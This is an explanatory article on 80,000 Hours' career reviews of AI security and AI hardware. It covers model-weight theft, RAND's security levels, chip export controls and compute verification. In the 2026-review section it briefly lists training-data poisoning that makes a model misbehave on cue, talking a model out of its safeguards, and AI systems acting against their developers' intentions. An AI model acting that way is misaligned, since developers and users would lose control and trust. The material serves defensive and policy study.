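# 80,000 Hours' career reviews on information security and AI hardware

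## What are these two career reviews, and how did they come about?

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on how to enter them. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to help others as much as possible. It published a long article on information security careers in December 2022 and another on AI hardware in September 2023. Each article argues that people can lower the odds of an AI catastrophe by using a technical skill that most people associate with well-paid corporate jobs.

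80,000 Hours is a small organisation with a large readership. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reported 2024 spending of about $10.4 million, a workforce equivalent to 37 full-time people and 6.6 million website visits. Besides the website, it runs a podcast, a video programme, a job board, one-to-one advising and a service that draws up lists of candidates for employers. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported 50 staff, and about 20 more people joined in the first half of 2026.

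### How 80,000 Hours rates a career

A career review is an article by 80,000 Hours on one line of work. *AI hardware*, the current name of the second review, has the usual parts. It opens with a summary that lists pros and cons and notes who would suit the work. The verdict follows, in this case "Recommended", which means that the path may be the best way for someone well suited to it to have a social impact. A line below the verdict gives the depth of research, here a "medium-depth investigation". The body covers why the work might matter, what people in it do all day and how to get in from different starting points. The article also invites readers to book a call with an adviser.

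Behind the verdict is a way of comparing problems that effective altruists use widely. It has three parts:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go into it.
- Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve.

Multiplying the three factors together gives a rough estimate of the good that one more person does. The factors are the good done by solving one per cent of a problem, the percentage of the problem solved when resources grow by one per cent, and the percentage that one more person adds to those resources. A newcomer adds five per cent to the workforce in a field of twenty people but almost nothing in a field of twenty thousand, which is why 80,000 Hours cares so much about how crowded a field is.

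Two further considerations are about the individual. Personal fit is how well a given person is likely to do in the work. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that person gains from the work, whatever they do next.

*Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* explains in a page why 80,000 Hours made information security one of the careers it ranks highest. The organisation started from its view that AI and engineered pandemics are among the world's most pressing problems. It called security careers underrated, so that each talented entrant could add a lot, and reported that people at AI labs often found these roles hard to fill. It also cited a US government projection of 35 per cent job growth for security analysts between 2021 and 2031, and said that someone who never found a high-impact post would still have skills that employers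 pay for. It thought entrants would need "some technical knack" and advised against the path for anyone who wouldn't enjoy the job. Apart from the job projection, these are judgements that the organisation didn't quantify.

### Weights, chips and compute

Three technical terms carry most of the argument in both reviews.

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. It is slow and expensive, but the finished weights are just files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. A thief can also remove the safeguards that the developer added. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* notes that the method of theft can be unusual, such as reading secrets from the physical behaviour of a processor, or ordinary, such as an employee copying files to a personal account.

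AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and Google's Tensor Processing Units, are processors specialised for the calculations used to train and run AI models. General-purpose chips can do the same arithmetic, but they are so much slower and more expensive to use that in practice nobody can train a leading model on them.

Compute is the computing power that goes into training and running AI. In 2023, when the hardware review came out, training a leading model took thousands of AI chips running for months and cost tens of millions of dollars in compute alone. Compute is one of three main inputs to AI progress, along with data and ideas. It is the physical one, since someone has to manufacture, ship and install the chips. Compute governance means trying to steer AI development by tracking, limiting or setting conditions on access to these chips.

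The security review is largely about protecting things that already exist, such as model weights, while the hardware review is about the equipment needed to make new models.

### From a forum post to two reviews

The idea behind the information security review predates it by more than three years. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) while working at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the effective altruism movement. GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. They argued that security experts might be crucial to reducing risks from AI and biotechnology, and that Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded were struggling to hire them. The post is dated 20 June 2019 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. 80,000 Hours built the form that interested readers could use to hear about jobs.

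80,000 Hours put AI hardware on a list of promising ideas beyond its priority paths in 2020. A graduate student working near quantum computing hardware saw the suggestion, spent about 100 hours looking into it and wrote up the results as *What does it mean to become an expert in AI hardware*. When 80,000 Hours later published a full review of the subject, it included the student's post in the reading list.

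Jarrah Bloomfield wrote the first of the two reviews, *Information security in high-impact areas* (Bloomfield, 2022), with contributions from Jeffrey Ladish, who had co-written a 2022 forum post on information security and AI. The review opened with the 2016 theft of emails from Hillary Clinton's campaign chair, then discussed the organisations whose secrets might matter most to the world. It appeared on 18 December 2022, and 80,000 Hours posted a copy to the EA Forum on 16 January 2023. 80,000 Hours had already revised the text by the time it made information security a priority path in April 2023.

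The revision seems to have given AI more emphasis. An audio version from June 2023 includes a section on the security of advanced AI systems. The Bloomfield text on the forum has no matching passage and treats AI labs as one of several kinds of sensitive organisation.

Erich Grunewald wrote the hardware review. 80,000 Hours lists its first publication under September 2023 in the archive on its site, which fits Grunewald's estimate of the field's size "as of mid-2023". The archive also lists an "update" to the review in October 2021, almost two years earlier. Perhaps Grunewald's article replaced an earlier, shorter page, or perhaps the entry is a mistake.

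### The turn to AI in 2025

For more than a decade after its founding, 80,000 Hours gave advice on many causes, including global health, factory farming and nuclear war. AI had topped its list of problems since 2016, but the other problems also got substantial attention until the spring of 2025.

In a post to the EA Forum, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI means a system that can do almost all intellectual work better than people can. The organisation thought it plausible that AI companies would build one by 2030, though *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), on its own site, uses the looser phrase "within the next decade". The organisation's other two reasons were that laws and norms around the technology had not yet settled, so people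 could still influence them, and that it believed it could help more people do so.

This meant the website would set a much higher bar for new content unrelated to AI. Old articles would stay up but get less promotion. The organisation explained that it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first. It would judge new work by how much it helped AI go better, which still left room for subjects that AI makes more pressing, such as biosecurity.

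One commenter on the forum found the new direction valuable but argued that it belonged in a sister organisation under another name, because nobody could quickly rebuild the trust and search rankings that the careers service had gained over thirteen years. The organisation conceded that the trade-off was hard and said that it had considered a separate site, but explained that this would not have fixed the existing website's failure to reflect the urgency its staff felt. A year later, its position had, if anything, hardened. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes dangers from advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

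### New titles in 2026

The two reviews kept their original names for a year after the change of strategy. In April 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours site still listed "Information security in high-impact areas" and "Expert in AI hardware" among six AI-focused paths. By June, the 80,000 Hours archive listed them as "AI security" and "AI hardware".

Both reviews were renamed, but they were revised in quite different ways. For security, 80,000 Hours wrote a new article and thanked Bloomfield, among others. Bloomfield's original covered biology labs, government agencies and grantmaking foundations as well as AI companies, while the replacement is about AI throughout. One version of the new article must date from June 2026 or later, because it recounts how the AI company Anthropic announced a model with severe cybersecurity risks in April 2026, released a public version of the model eight weeks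 later and had to disable that public version within days on the US government's orders.

By July 2026 the hardware review had a new title, but its text was essentially the same as in December 2025, when 80,000 Hours called it *Expert in AI hardware*. The review had been about AI from the beginning, so the new strategy gave less reason to rewrite it. It still gave GPT-4, a model from March 2023, as its example of the frontier, and its estimate of the field's size dated from mid-2023 and was no longer current.

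By July, 80,000 Hours also had a third article related to both, *Technical governance*, on using technical knowledge to design and enforce AI policy. It refers readers to the hardware review for more on jobs in chip regulation.

The shorter titles matter little, because 80,000 Hours was renaming pages across its site, changing "Be a founder" to "Founding new organisations", for instance. The growth of the AI list matters more. 80,000 Hours had published a review of AI safety fieldbuilding on 9 April, and by November its site menu had nine AI-focused paths. Macrostrategy research, advocacy and grantmaking were the additions since spring, while "AI security" and "AI hardware" kept those names. Late that month, 80,000 Hours added a review of AI safety work in national security, which lists "AI security" and "Technical governance" as related paths.

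### Who wrote the advice, and who pays for it

Grunewald had a professional stake in the field he was encouraging others to join. He was an associate researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that works on compute governance. IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance* explains that he wrote the review as a contractor for 80,000 Hours, and that it builds on his work in the think tank's compute governance team. The review discloses his IAPS job only in its last footnote. His view of how badly the field needed people is therefore an insider's, though in a field this young it would have been hard to find an author who knew the material and had no such tie.

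80,000 Hours' main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The 2019 post on security careers therefore came from staff of the organisation that pays for much of 80,000 Hours' work. One of its two authors, Muehlhauser, now leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance. This doesn't show that the advice is wrong, and a funder that can't find security experts for its grantees is well placed to know that there is a shortage. But 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy aren't independent of each other when they agree that the world needs more such people.

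80,000 Hours doesn't always tell readers that Coefficient Giving funds it. "Technical governance" calls Coefficient Giving "our main funder" where it lists the organisation among places to work. "AI security" suggests that readers apply to Coefficient Giving for money to change careers, and lists one of its funds among the grantmakers they might work for, but doesn't mention the funding relationship in either place.

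## Why did 80,000 Hours recommend information security, and does the case hold?

Bloomfield opened the information security review with the hack of John Podesta's email to show how much can depend on one security team. In March 2016 Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, got a forged email warning that someone had his Gmail password and that he should change it at once. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, knew the trick because the campaign was getting dozens of such emails, but he wrote to a colleague that this one was "legitimate", which he later said was a typo for "illegitimate". Podesta or one of his staff clicked the link, and Russian intelligence hackers leaked his emails in the last weeks of the election. Bloomfield claims only that the leak may have played a part in Clinton's defeat, and nobody can know whether it cost her the presidency.

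### The original argument

Bloomfield then argued that some organisations hold far more dangerous secrets than a campaign does. A biology lab may have genetic sequences that would help someone engineer a pandemic, and an AI lab may have technology that could do great harm in the wrong hands. Criminals and governments both have reasons to steal such things, and they may be less careful with them than the owner is. 80,000 Hours relied heavily on this point when it made security a priority path in 2023, arguing that theft can pass an invention from cautious people to "far more reckless or dangerous people".

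Theft can also intensify the race to build AI. Zabel and Muehlhauser argued in 2019 that cyberattacks on leading AI projects could destabilise the competition between them, so that someone deploys a very powerful system before doing the safety research and testing it needs. This is plausible, but espionage can also have the opposite effect, because a government that learns its rival is well behind has less reason to hurry.

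The remaining two claims are about the career itself. They are that the skills are marketable elsewhere, which gives people a fallback, and that defensive work seldom does harm. Bloomfield reasoned that when hackers break into a company, much of the damage falls on people who trusted it with their data, so preventing the attack helps even if the company does little good.

That reasoning suits a bank or a hospital better than an AI lab, because protecting a lab's secrets also protects its lead over everyone else. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* recommends security careers, but the arguments it lists against them include the possibility that better security may concentrate power or provoke a pre-emptive strike. Abbey Chaver, who works for Coefficient Giving, wrote the post as a personal view.

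Bloomfield also warned that many security jobs achieve little. Many organisations have a security team mainly to satisfy regulators and customers, and apply the standards without caring whether they stop attacks. Security professionals often realise that they are barely making their employer safer. So the career argument only works for people who find an employer that has something worth protecting and wants to protect it. Bloomfield was similarly cautious about government jobs because bureaucracies resist change, and suggested that people in them regularly reassess whether their work matters.

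### When model weights became the centre of the case

The forum copy of Bloomfield's review refers to "powerful AI technology", just as the 2019 post had referred to AI-related intellectual property, and never mentions model weights. But 80,000 Hours had already discussed the theft of trained models with Nova DasSarma, a security specialist, in a June 2022 podcast, six months before the review. Its April 2023 priority-path announcement listed the details of "an extremely powerful AI model" as one of two things hackers might steal, and the June 2023 narration of Bloomfield's review included an added part on advanced AI systems.

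Over the following year, protecting model weights became central to the case. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had contributed to the review and had once worked on Anthropic's security team, gave a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. A few months later the American research institute RAND published the full version of a study that Ladish had praised in the talk (RAND, 2024). Its researchers had interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and senior staff at AI companies.

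RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first is that training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief would need only the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training.

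The second reason is that a model's weights are easier to protect than its architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice. Most people who use a model also don't need to read its weights, so a company can put them behind an interface that makes copying difficult.

80,000 Hours covered the subject in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with one of the study's authors, and again in *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). In 2026, it replaced Bloomfield's text with a new one, whose first example of how a security failure could lead to disaster was a rogue state stealing weights.

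### Do employers need security staff who share their mission?

An AI lab or a foundation could hire ordinary security professionals, so 80,000 Hours' readers would add much only if that didn't work for some reason.

The 2019 post drew on Open Philanthropy's own difficulty hiring. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help its grantees in February 2018 and still had nobody sixteen months later. Zabel and Muehlhauser attributed this partly to a "seller's market" in which the best people could manage large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. The job was also unusual, carried little prestige in the field and fitted no standard job title. Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to judge candidates well, and was wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought people who already cared about catastrophic risks would mind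 the job's drawbacks less and think harder about attacks by states.

Bloomfield made the related claim that a person who understands an organisation's cause can tailor its security to the harms it most wants to prevent, whereas standard advice is about profits and regulations. A commenter on the EA Forum thought the case for the career rested on this claim and found it surprising. They asked whether an organisation couldn't just hire contractors and explain how its needs differ.

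Bloomfield replied with two examples. In the first, a company with altruistic goals hired contractors to reduce the risk of a breach that would derail its mission. Although the company explained its motives clearly, the contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure business customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company "loses a sale". In the second, Bloomfield asked the head of security at a large technology company about the damage to the world if an AI start-up's technology leaked. One answer was that AI labs should buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield pointed out that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The security chief first replied that nobody could sue the lab over that, but then agreed.

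Both anecdotes come from someone with a view to defend, and the second also gives some evidence against that view. The security chief had missed the point but accepted it within one conversation, which suggests that an experienced professional can learn this kind of context fairly quickly.

The commenter took the examples seriously but concluded that if the trouble is that experts don't grasp the mission, a small consultancy could teach organisations to choose and brief contractors, and relatively few people would need to retrain. Another commenter, who had worked in security for more than six years, replied that a consultancy isn't responsible for the outcome in the way an in-house head of security is. That seems right for any organisation large enough to have one. But head of security is a senior post, and a third commenter pointed out that such people are scarce across the industry and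 that effective altruists tend to be early or midway in their careers.

Later hiring suggests that the problem was worst for small, unusual employers. Ladish said that Anthropic's security team had two part-timers in 2022. By February 2024 it had a few dozen people, was due to double, and had a leader with long experience at Google. An AI company with money and interesting problems can evidently recruit from the ordinary market, while a foundation looking for one generalist in 2018 had much less to offer.

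The 2019 post's forecasts of demand now look cautious. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there were openings for 3 to 15 security experts in work on catastrophic risks. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and called more than 75 "plausible". Chaver later estimated that about 120 people had made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against catastrophic risks, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full-time. Chaver's count includes researchers and the forecast was about vacancies, so they don't measure quite the same thing, but demand still seems to have passed 25 well before 2029.

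### The original routes into the work

Bloomfield suggested that readers first try security out, at little or no cost. They could work through hacking exercises on sites such as OverTheWire and HackTheBox, join a university team for capture the flag contests (in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems), scan their home network for weaknesses, or build and secure a web server.

One main way into information security was a degree in computer science or a similar subject, with at least one course in machine learning and preferably a part-time IT job alongside. The other was a junior job in IT support or software, where many security specialists started. Certifications such as CompTIA Security+ could help people without a degree get a first job, but the exams can be expensive and none is compulsory.

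For that first job, Bloomfield preferred defensive work to offensive work. A small nonprofit that can afford one security person needs someone who can look after laptops, cloud accounts and staff habits. People paid to break into systems mostly work for consultancies, where they can't choose their clients and don't see how hard it is to fix what they find. Bloomfield also advised spending the first few years somewhere that already does security well, such as a technology company, a bank, a specialist firm or a government agency, because high-impact organisations are often too small to train a beginner.

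This advice is sensible but slow to produce results. It also doesn't mean everyone in IT should switch to security. *We need non-cybersecurity people too*, another EA Forum post, said people in IT operations and software engineering could have a high impact without moving to security.

### The 2026 review

The article that replaced Bloomfield's is for more experienced people. 80,000 Hours first labelled "AI security" as "Recommended" in June 2026, then within days changed this to "Recommended for those with security experience". It says this is because security people can learn what they need about AI by themselves or on the job, while AI specialists would take much longer to learn security. Many leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and sometimes reinvent existing methods.

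In 2023, Bloomfield argued that outsiders struggle to understand the mission. Three years later, 80,000 Hours treats security skill as scarce and the context as easy to learn, which more or less settles the argument over contractors in the first commenter's favour.

The work now has three parts:

- Protecting AI from outside attackers, who might steal weights, tamper with training data so that a model misbehaves on cue, or talk a released model out of its safeguards.
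- Containing AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, a risk that Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 after recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
- Checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI, which overlaps with the hardware career.

80,000 Hours says that shortages are worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. It tells experienced people to apply for jobs straight away. It advises beginners to quickly become expert in one narrow subject, join a research fellowship or work in a leading academic group. It no longer describes entering the field through a help desk job or a general IT degree.

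The change is awkward for anyone who took the original advice when it was published. A reader who saw the review in December 2022 and started a three-year degree the following autumn would have graduated in the summer of 2026, just as 80,000 Hours narrowed its recommendation to people who already had experience. That graduate can still follow the early-career suggestions, but the article is no longer aimed mainly at them.

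### How well do companies protect their weights?

RAND's study gave the field a common scale of five security levels. Each level describes which attackers a system can probably stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access controls on sensitive files |
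| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, mandatory outside reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
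| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND said in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed deeply about the last two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state that prioritized a target.

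Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. He argued that they needed level 5 because the strongest states would badly want the best models. He said companies might not get there alone. He guessed that reaching level 5 could take about a third of an AI company's budget, so a company that paid for it would fall behind competitors that didn't.

Two years later, companies had improved slightly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 post, puts the leading ones at roughly level 3, with some level 4 measures at Anthropic. It also lists Anthropic's security lapses. In March 2026 the company accidentally exposed information about its unreleased Mythos model, and then source code for its programming tool. In April a group of unauthorised users reached a preview of Mythos through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. None of these incidents was a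 theft of weights, but they were fairly basic failures at a company that takes security more seriously than most.

Anthropic acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its readiness in several areas, and lists security first. A commentary on its latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's safety policy has no formal threshold for offensive hacking, yet hacking prompted more of the changes in the document than anything else, including changes to weight security.

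Most of the pressure on companies still comes from voluntary commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies and lists weight security among their shared components. According to Chaver, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw on RAND's study. But a company can name a security level in its policy without reaching it, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* found no sign that the US government would compel companies to reach one. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would class the theft of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This would give such thefts a specific legal status, but it would not oblige companies to reach level 4.

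80,000 Hours' original claim that information security work is needed has held up well. The best-resourced companies still can't count on keeping out a determined state, and the theft of their models would now be much more dangerous.

### What can weight security achieve if rivals distil?

A rival can benefit from someone else's model without breaking in, by asking it many questions through ordinary accounts and training its own model on the answers. 80,000 Hours names this technique, called distillation, as a threat in the 2026 review because the copy can have the original's abilities without its safeguards. RAND treats it as a separate route that strong protection elsewhere doesn't close. Companies can limit how many questions one account may ask, which RAND includes at level 3, but they can't close the route entirely because they sell the answers.

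This weakens the claim that better security would make a race less intense. If competitors can narrow the gap by distilling released models, securing those models' weights slows the competitors less than the 2019 and 2022 arguments assumed.

Distillation matters less for misuse, and much less for models that a company keeps to itself. A stolen copy is exact and ready to run, whereas a rival that distills a model needs chips and staff to train a new one, which can learn only from the answers the rival can get. Outsiders can't query an internal model, so they would have to steal it or get access from someone inside. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should harden internal models first, since these may be stronger than anything on sale and some have no safeguards. Weight security matters most for models like the stronger "Model 2", which Axios reported Anthropic had no plans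 to release.

### Do the skills still sell?

The fallback argument rests on the general job market. Bloomfield cited median pay of over $100,000 for US security analysts in 2021, and 80,000 Hours added the government's projection of 35 per cent more jobs by 2031. Both figures cover the whole occupation, so they don't measure how hard it is for a beginner to get a first job. Employment can grow quickly while employers mostly want experienced people.

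The part of the market that 80,000 Hours cares about is clearly short of experienced people. Chaver says the field most lacks mid-career security engineers from leading AI labs, large cloud companies or national security, along with people who know AI systems in depth. 80,000 Hours also says there is far more junior than senior talent. A newcomer may therefore face stiff competition even though the field is short of people.

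The 35 per cent projection also predates AI models that can do much of the technical work. The Firefox browser team fixed more security bugs in its first month using Mythos than in the whole of the previous year. That could mean more work for defenders, who have to check and fix what the models find, or fewer openings for juniors, who used to learn by finding simple bugs. Bloomfield had expected AI to change the field, which is why the review recommended that students take a machine-learning course. People with several years' experience can probably still rely on the fallback, but for someone choosing a degree now, it is a good deal less certain than 80,000 Hours suggested in 2023.

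## Why did 80,000 Hours recommend AI hardware expertise, and does the case hold?

In 2020, AI hardware was one short entry on 80,000 Hours' list of career ideas beyond its priority paths. 80,000 Hours suggested that experts could forecast AI progress, advise governments on trade in specialised chips, help AI projects prove how much compute they were using, and help safety-minded labs get the hardware they needed. It did not say which jobs would involve this work.

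The graduate student who spent about 100 hours on that question found many possible jobs but no obvious choice. The options included university research, chip start-ups, think tanks, government research agencies and the White House science office. The student's first choice was technical research with occasional periods in government, and their fallback was quantum computing. When a reader asked which path looked best, the student leaned towards hardware security for AI, partly because it seemed less likely than other hardware work to speed up AI without making it safer.

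The student had doubted that forecasters needed another hardware expert, since someone at Open Philanthropy had already written a detailed forecast. A researcher who worked on such forecasts disagreed. The existing forecast relied on the sale price of chips, for instance, which leaves out the costs of electricity, data centres and networking. But the researcher mostly wanted more people in industry who would answer questions, and an engineer can do that without changing jobs.

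### Why chips offer a point of control

Erich Grunewald made a much fuller case in 80,000 Hours' 2023 review. Grunewald's argument starts with the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a leading model. The review quotes a 2020 analysis by Saif Khan, which estimated that AI chips are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as general-purpose processors for this work. Khan also estimated that using older AI chips raises costs and delays at least tenfold. A government that controls only the newest chips can therefore greatly slow a project, even if older ones are easy to buy.

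Compute is also easier to govern than data and ideas. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, but a chip is a physical object that can only be in one place. Inspectors can count chips and work out how much calculation they could do. Big projects are hard to hide because large clusters use enormous amounts of electricity and, as Grunewald noted, the chips for a training run had to be in the same facility to exchange data quickly.

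Few companies can make these chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The machines that print the circuits cost about $150 million each. A new competitor can't quickly replace TSMC or the machines, so a handful of governments can decide who gets the chips.

Most of the jobs Grunewald had in mind were in research, many of them at Washington think tanks. A forecaster might estimate how quickly the computing power a dollar buys is doubling. Other researchers might map the supply chain, design ways to monitor large training runs, or test hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into chips or servers that help enforce or check rules about their use. Experts could also advise officials or work in government themselves. Grunewald thought the government work might be some of the most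 important but couldn't yet say what those jobs would look like.

This list does not include the 2020 suggestion about meeting the hardware needs of safety-minded labs. Leaving it out seems wise, because supplying more chips to a careful lab still leads to more AI development.

### What Nvidia did with one specification

The first US restrictions on AI chip exports to China, in October 2022, are the best example of why governments need this expertise. They covered chips that had high processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds.

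A month later, Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, which was legal to export because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) thought it looked like a repackaged A100. Nvidia had said that the restrictions could affect about $400 million of sales in a single quarter. Nvidia made a similar change to its next flagship chip, the H100, Fortune (2023) reported.

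The same analyst called the slower connection a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together. But each chip could still calculate as fast as before, and engineers can often arrange a training run so that the chips exchange less data. Judging whether 400 gigabytes per second would hold anyone back required knowing how companies train large models. 80,000 Hours uses this case in "Technical governance" to argue that officials can agree on a goal and still fail because of how they define a chip.

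The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, took a year to close the gap. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that BIS stopped using data-exchange speed as a test, so a chip above the performance threshold needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data. BIS also limited performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. Without this limit, a company could have sold more small, efficient chips that each stayed under the threshold. Exporters also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the threshold.

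Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to meet the new limits. The Trump administration halted exports of it in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The administration also announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Biden administration had issued that January. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026.

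A good hardware engineer in the right office might have spotted the A800 problem in 2022. The later reversals were mostly about what the government wanted, and an engineer would have had far less influence over them. Grunewald's case is strongest where officials have already chosen a goal and need help reaching it.

### Routes in, and the pull of industry

Grunewald wrote that the field mostly needed knowledge that comes from years of studying or working with hardware, so how well the advice suits a reader depends heavily on their existing experience.

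Experienced engineers could apply for policy fellowships or research posts straight away. Some would have to start as research assistants, but others could move directly into senior roles, especially if they already knew something about AI governance. Engineers could also stay in their jobs and advise researchers, much as the forecaster had hoped in reply to the student.

80,000 Hours advises graduates with a relevant degree but no experience to consider building career capital at a chip company, ideally one like Nvidia that makes AI chips. A degree alone might be enough to start in policy in Washington, though 80,000 Hours suggests adding policy experience, such as a prestigious fellowship.

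Grunewald thought it was unclear whether someone starting from scratch should choose hardware, unless the subject especially excited or suited them. Industry jobs typically require a degree in computer engineering, which demands strong maths and science, and a master's may help.

The route through industry can cause one of the harms that the review warns about. Better or cheaper chips speed up AI, and Nvidia pays its engineers to make better chips. A graduate who followed the advice could help design the next chip that fits just under an export limit. Grunewald acknowledged that the effect of industry jobs could be ambiguous or negative, and that people might find the pay hard to give up. The suggested precautions were to save more than usual, donate everything earned above a set amount, and stay close to people who share one's values. These might help, but they rely on willpower. In "Technical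 governance", 80,000 Hours says the pay gap between industry and policy work widens with seniority, so the engineers whom the field most needs would have to give up the most pay.

Governance work carries risks too. Limiting access to chips could raise tensions between countries or concentrate power among those who still have them. Monitoring how companies use chips could invade people's privacy, and bad actors could exploit the monitoring system.

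A rule the US introduced in November 2026 illustrates the first of these risks. It is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres abroad, but it also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the US thinks people may divert them from there. AFP's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026) reports that Singapore responded within two days. This is mild friction between friendly governments, but it shows that controls aimed at one country can burden others.

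### How many people do this work?

Grunewald estimated that in mid-2023 the equivalent of 3–12 people worked full-time on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware, and the equivalent of 10–20 on other compute governance projects. Grunewald made the estimate informally, by asking some people, adding up everyone they knew of and allowing for uncertainty at the upper end. It covers only people whose motive was to reduce existential risk, and it leaves out support staff.

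If those numbers were right, one more full-time person would have added 5 to 10 per cent to the compute governance workforce. That is a strong argument for joining, though Grunewald was careful not to say how many people the field needed. Researchers had told Grunewald that the need for hardware expertise was strong but might not last five years. They disagreed, or at least weren't sure, about whether a few experts would be enough. In some areas of hardware, nobody working on existential risk was an expert, so the first person to learn one of those areas might add much more than another generalist.

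Tom Milton, who runs the British hardware lab Amodo Design, gave a newer figure in an autumn 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He estimated that about 50 engineers worldwide work on compute verification, meaning technical methods for confirming what a group of AI chips is doing.

The field has probably grown, but the estimates of 10–20 and 50 people can't show by how much because they count different groups. Milton counts engineers in one specialism, whatever their motive and however many hours they work. Grunewald's estimate covers a wider range of work, including policy research, so it would include a think-tank analyst who studies export controls. But it covers only people worried about existential risk, so it would leave out an engineer who builds verification devices because the problem is interesting.

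80,000 Hours still gave the mid-2023 figures in July 2026, so someone deciding then had to rely on a three-year-old estimate of how crowded the field was.

### Why verification needs hardware people

Interest in an agreement to slow AI down has made verification one of the more pressing uses of hardware skill. Tim Fist, in a 2026 discussion published by the Center for Humane Technology, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all recently expressed support for having the option of a global slowdown or pause. The US and China would be unlikely to accept one if neither could check that the other was complying.

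The crudest check is to switch the data centres off. Milton points out that this would also stop all the useful work the chips do, which makes a deal much harder to accept. A better arrangement would let operators keep running existing models for users while proving that they weren't training new ones.

Amodo is testing a way to do this. The data centre runs an agreed model as usual, and a separate server repeats the work. Inspectors then compare the results with the traffic on the data centre's network. If the agreed model accounts for all the traffic, there is little room for a hidden training run, because training makes chips exchange large amounts of data. The same model can give slightly different results on different machines, so the check has to allow for harmless variation without leaving a gap for cheating. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a related prototype, which checks that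 answers come from a particular set of model weights.

None of this is ready. Engineers would have to design the equipment, test its security, let both sides try to break it and then manufacture enough of it. Mechanisms built into the chips would take longer, because they have to wait for a new generation of chips. Milton said that if governments made a deal the following month, shutting data centres down would be the only option. Milton's company builds these tools and would gain from more investment in them, but hardware generally has long lead times. Those lead times are also a good reason to train people before governments ask for them.

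### Has compute stayed vital?

In 2023 Grunewald thought it "very likely" that access to affordable compute would remain vitally important for at least five years. That period runs until September 2028, so the forecast can't be fully judged yet. Grunewald said it could prove wrong if data ran short, or if algorithms suddenly improved enough for people to train powerful models with little compute.

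China's progress is the most serious test of the case for AI hardware expertise. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that the best Chinese models were only six months behind the best American ones, although China has far less computing power. That looks like evidence that compute matters less than Grunewald believed.

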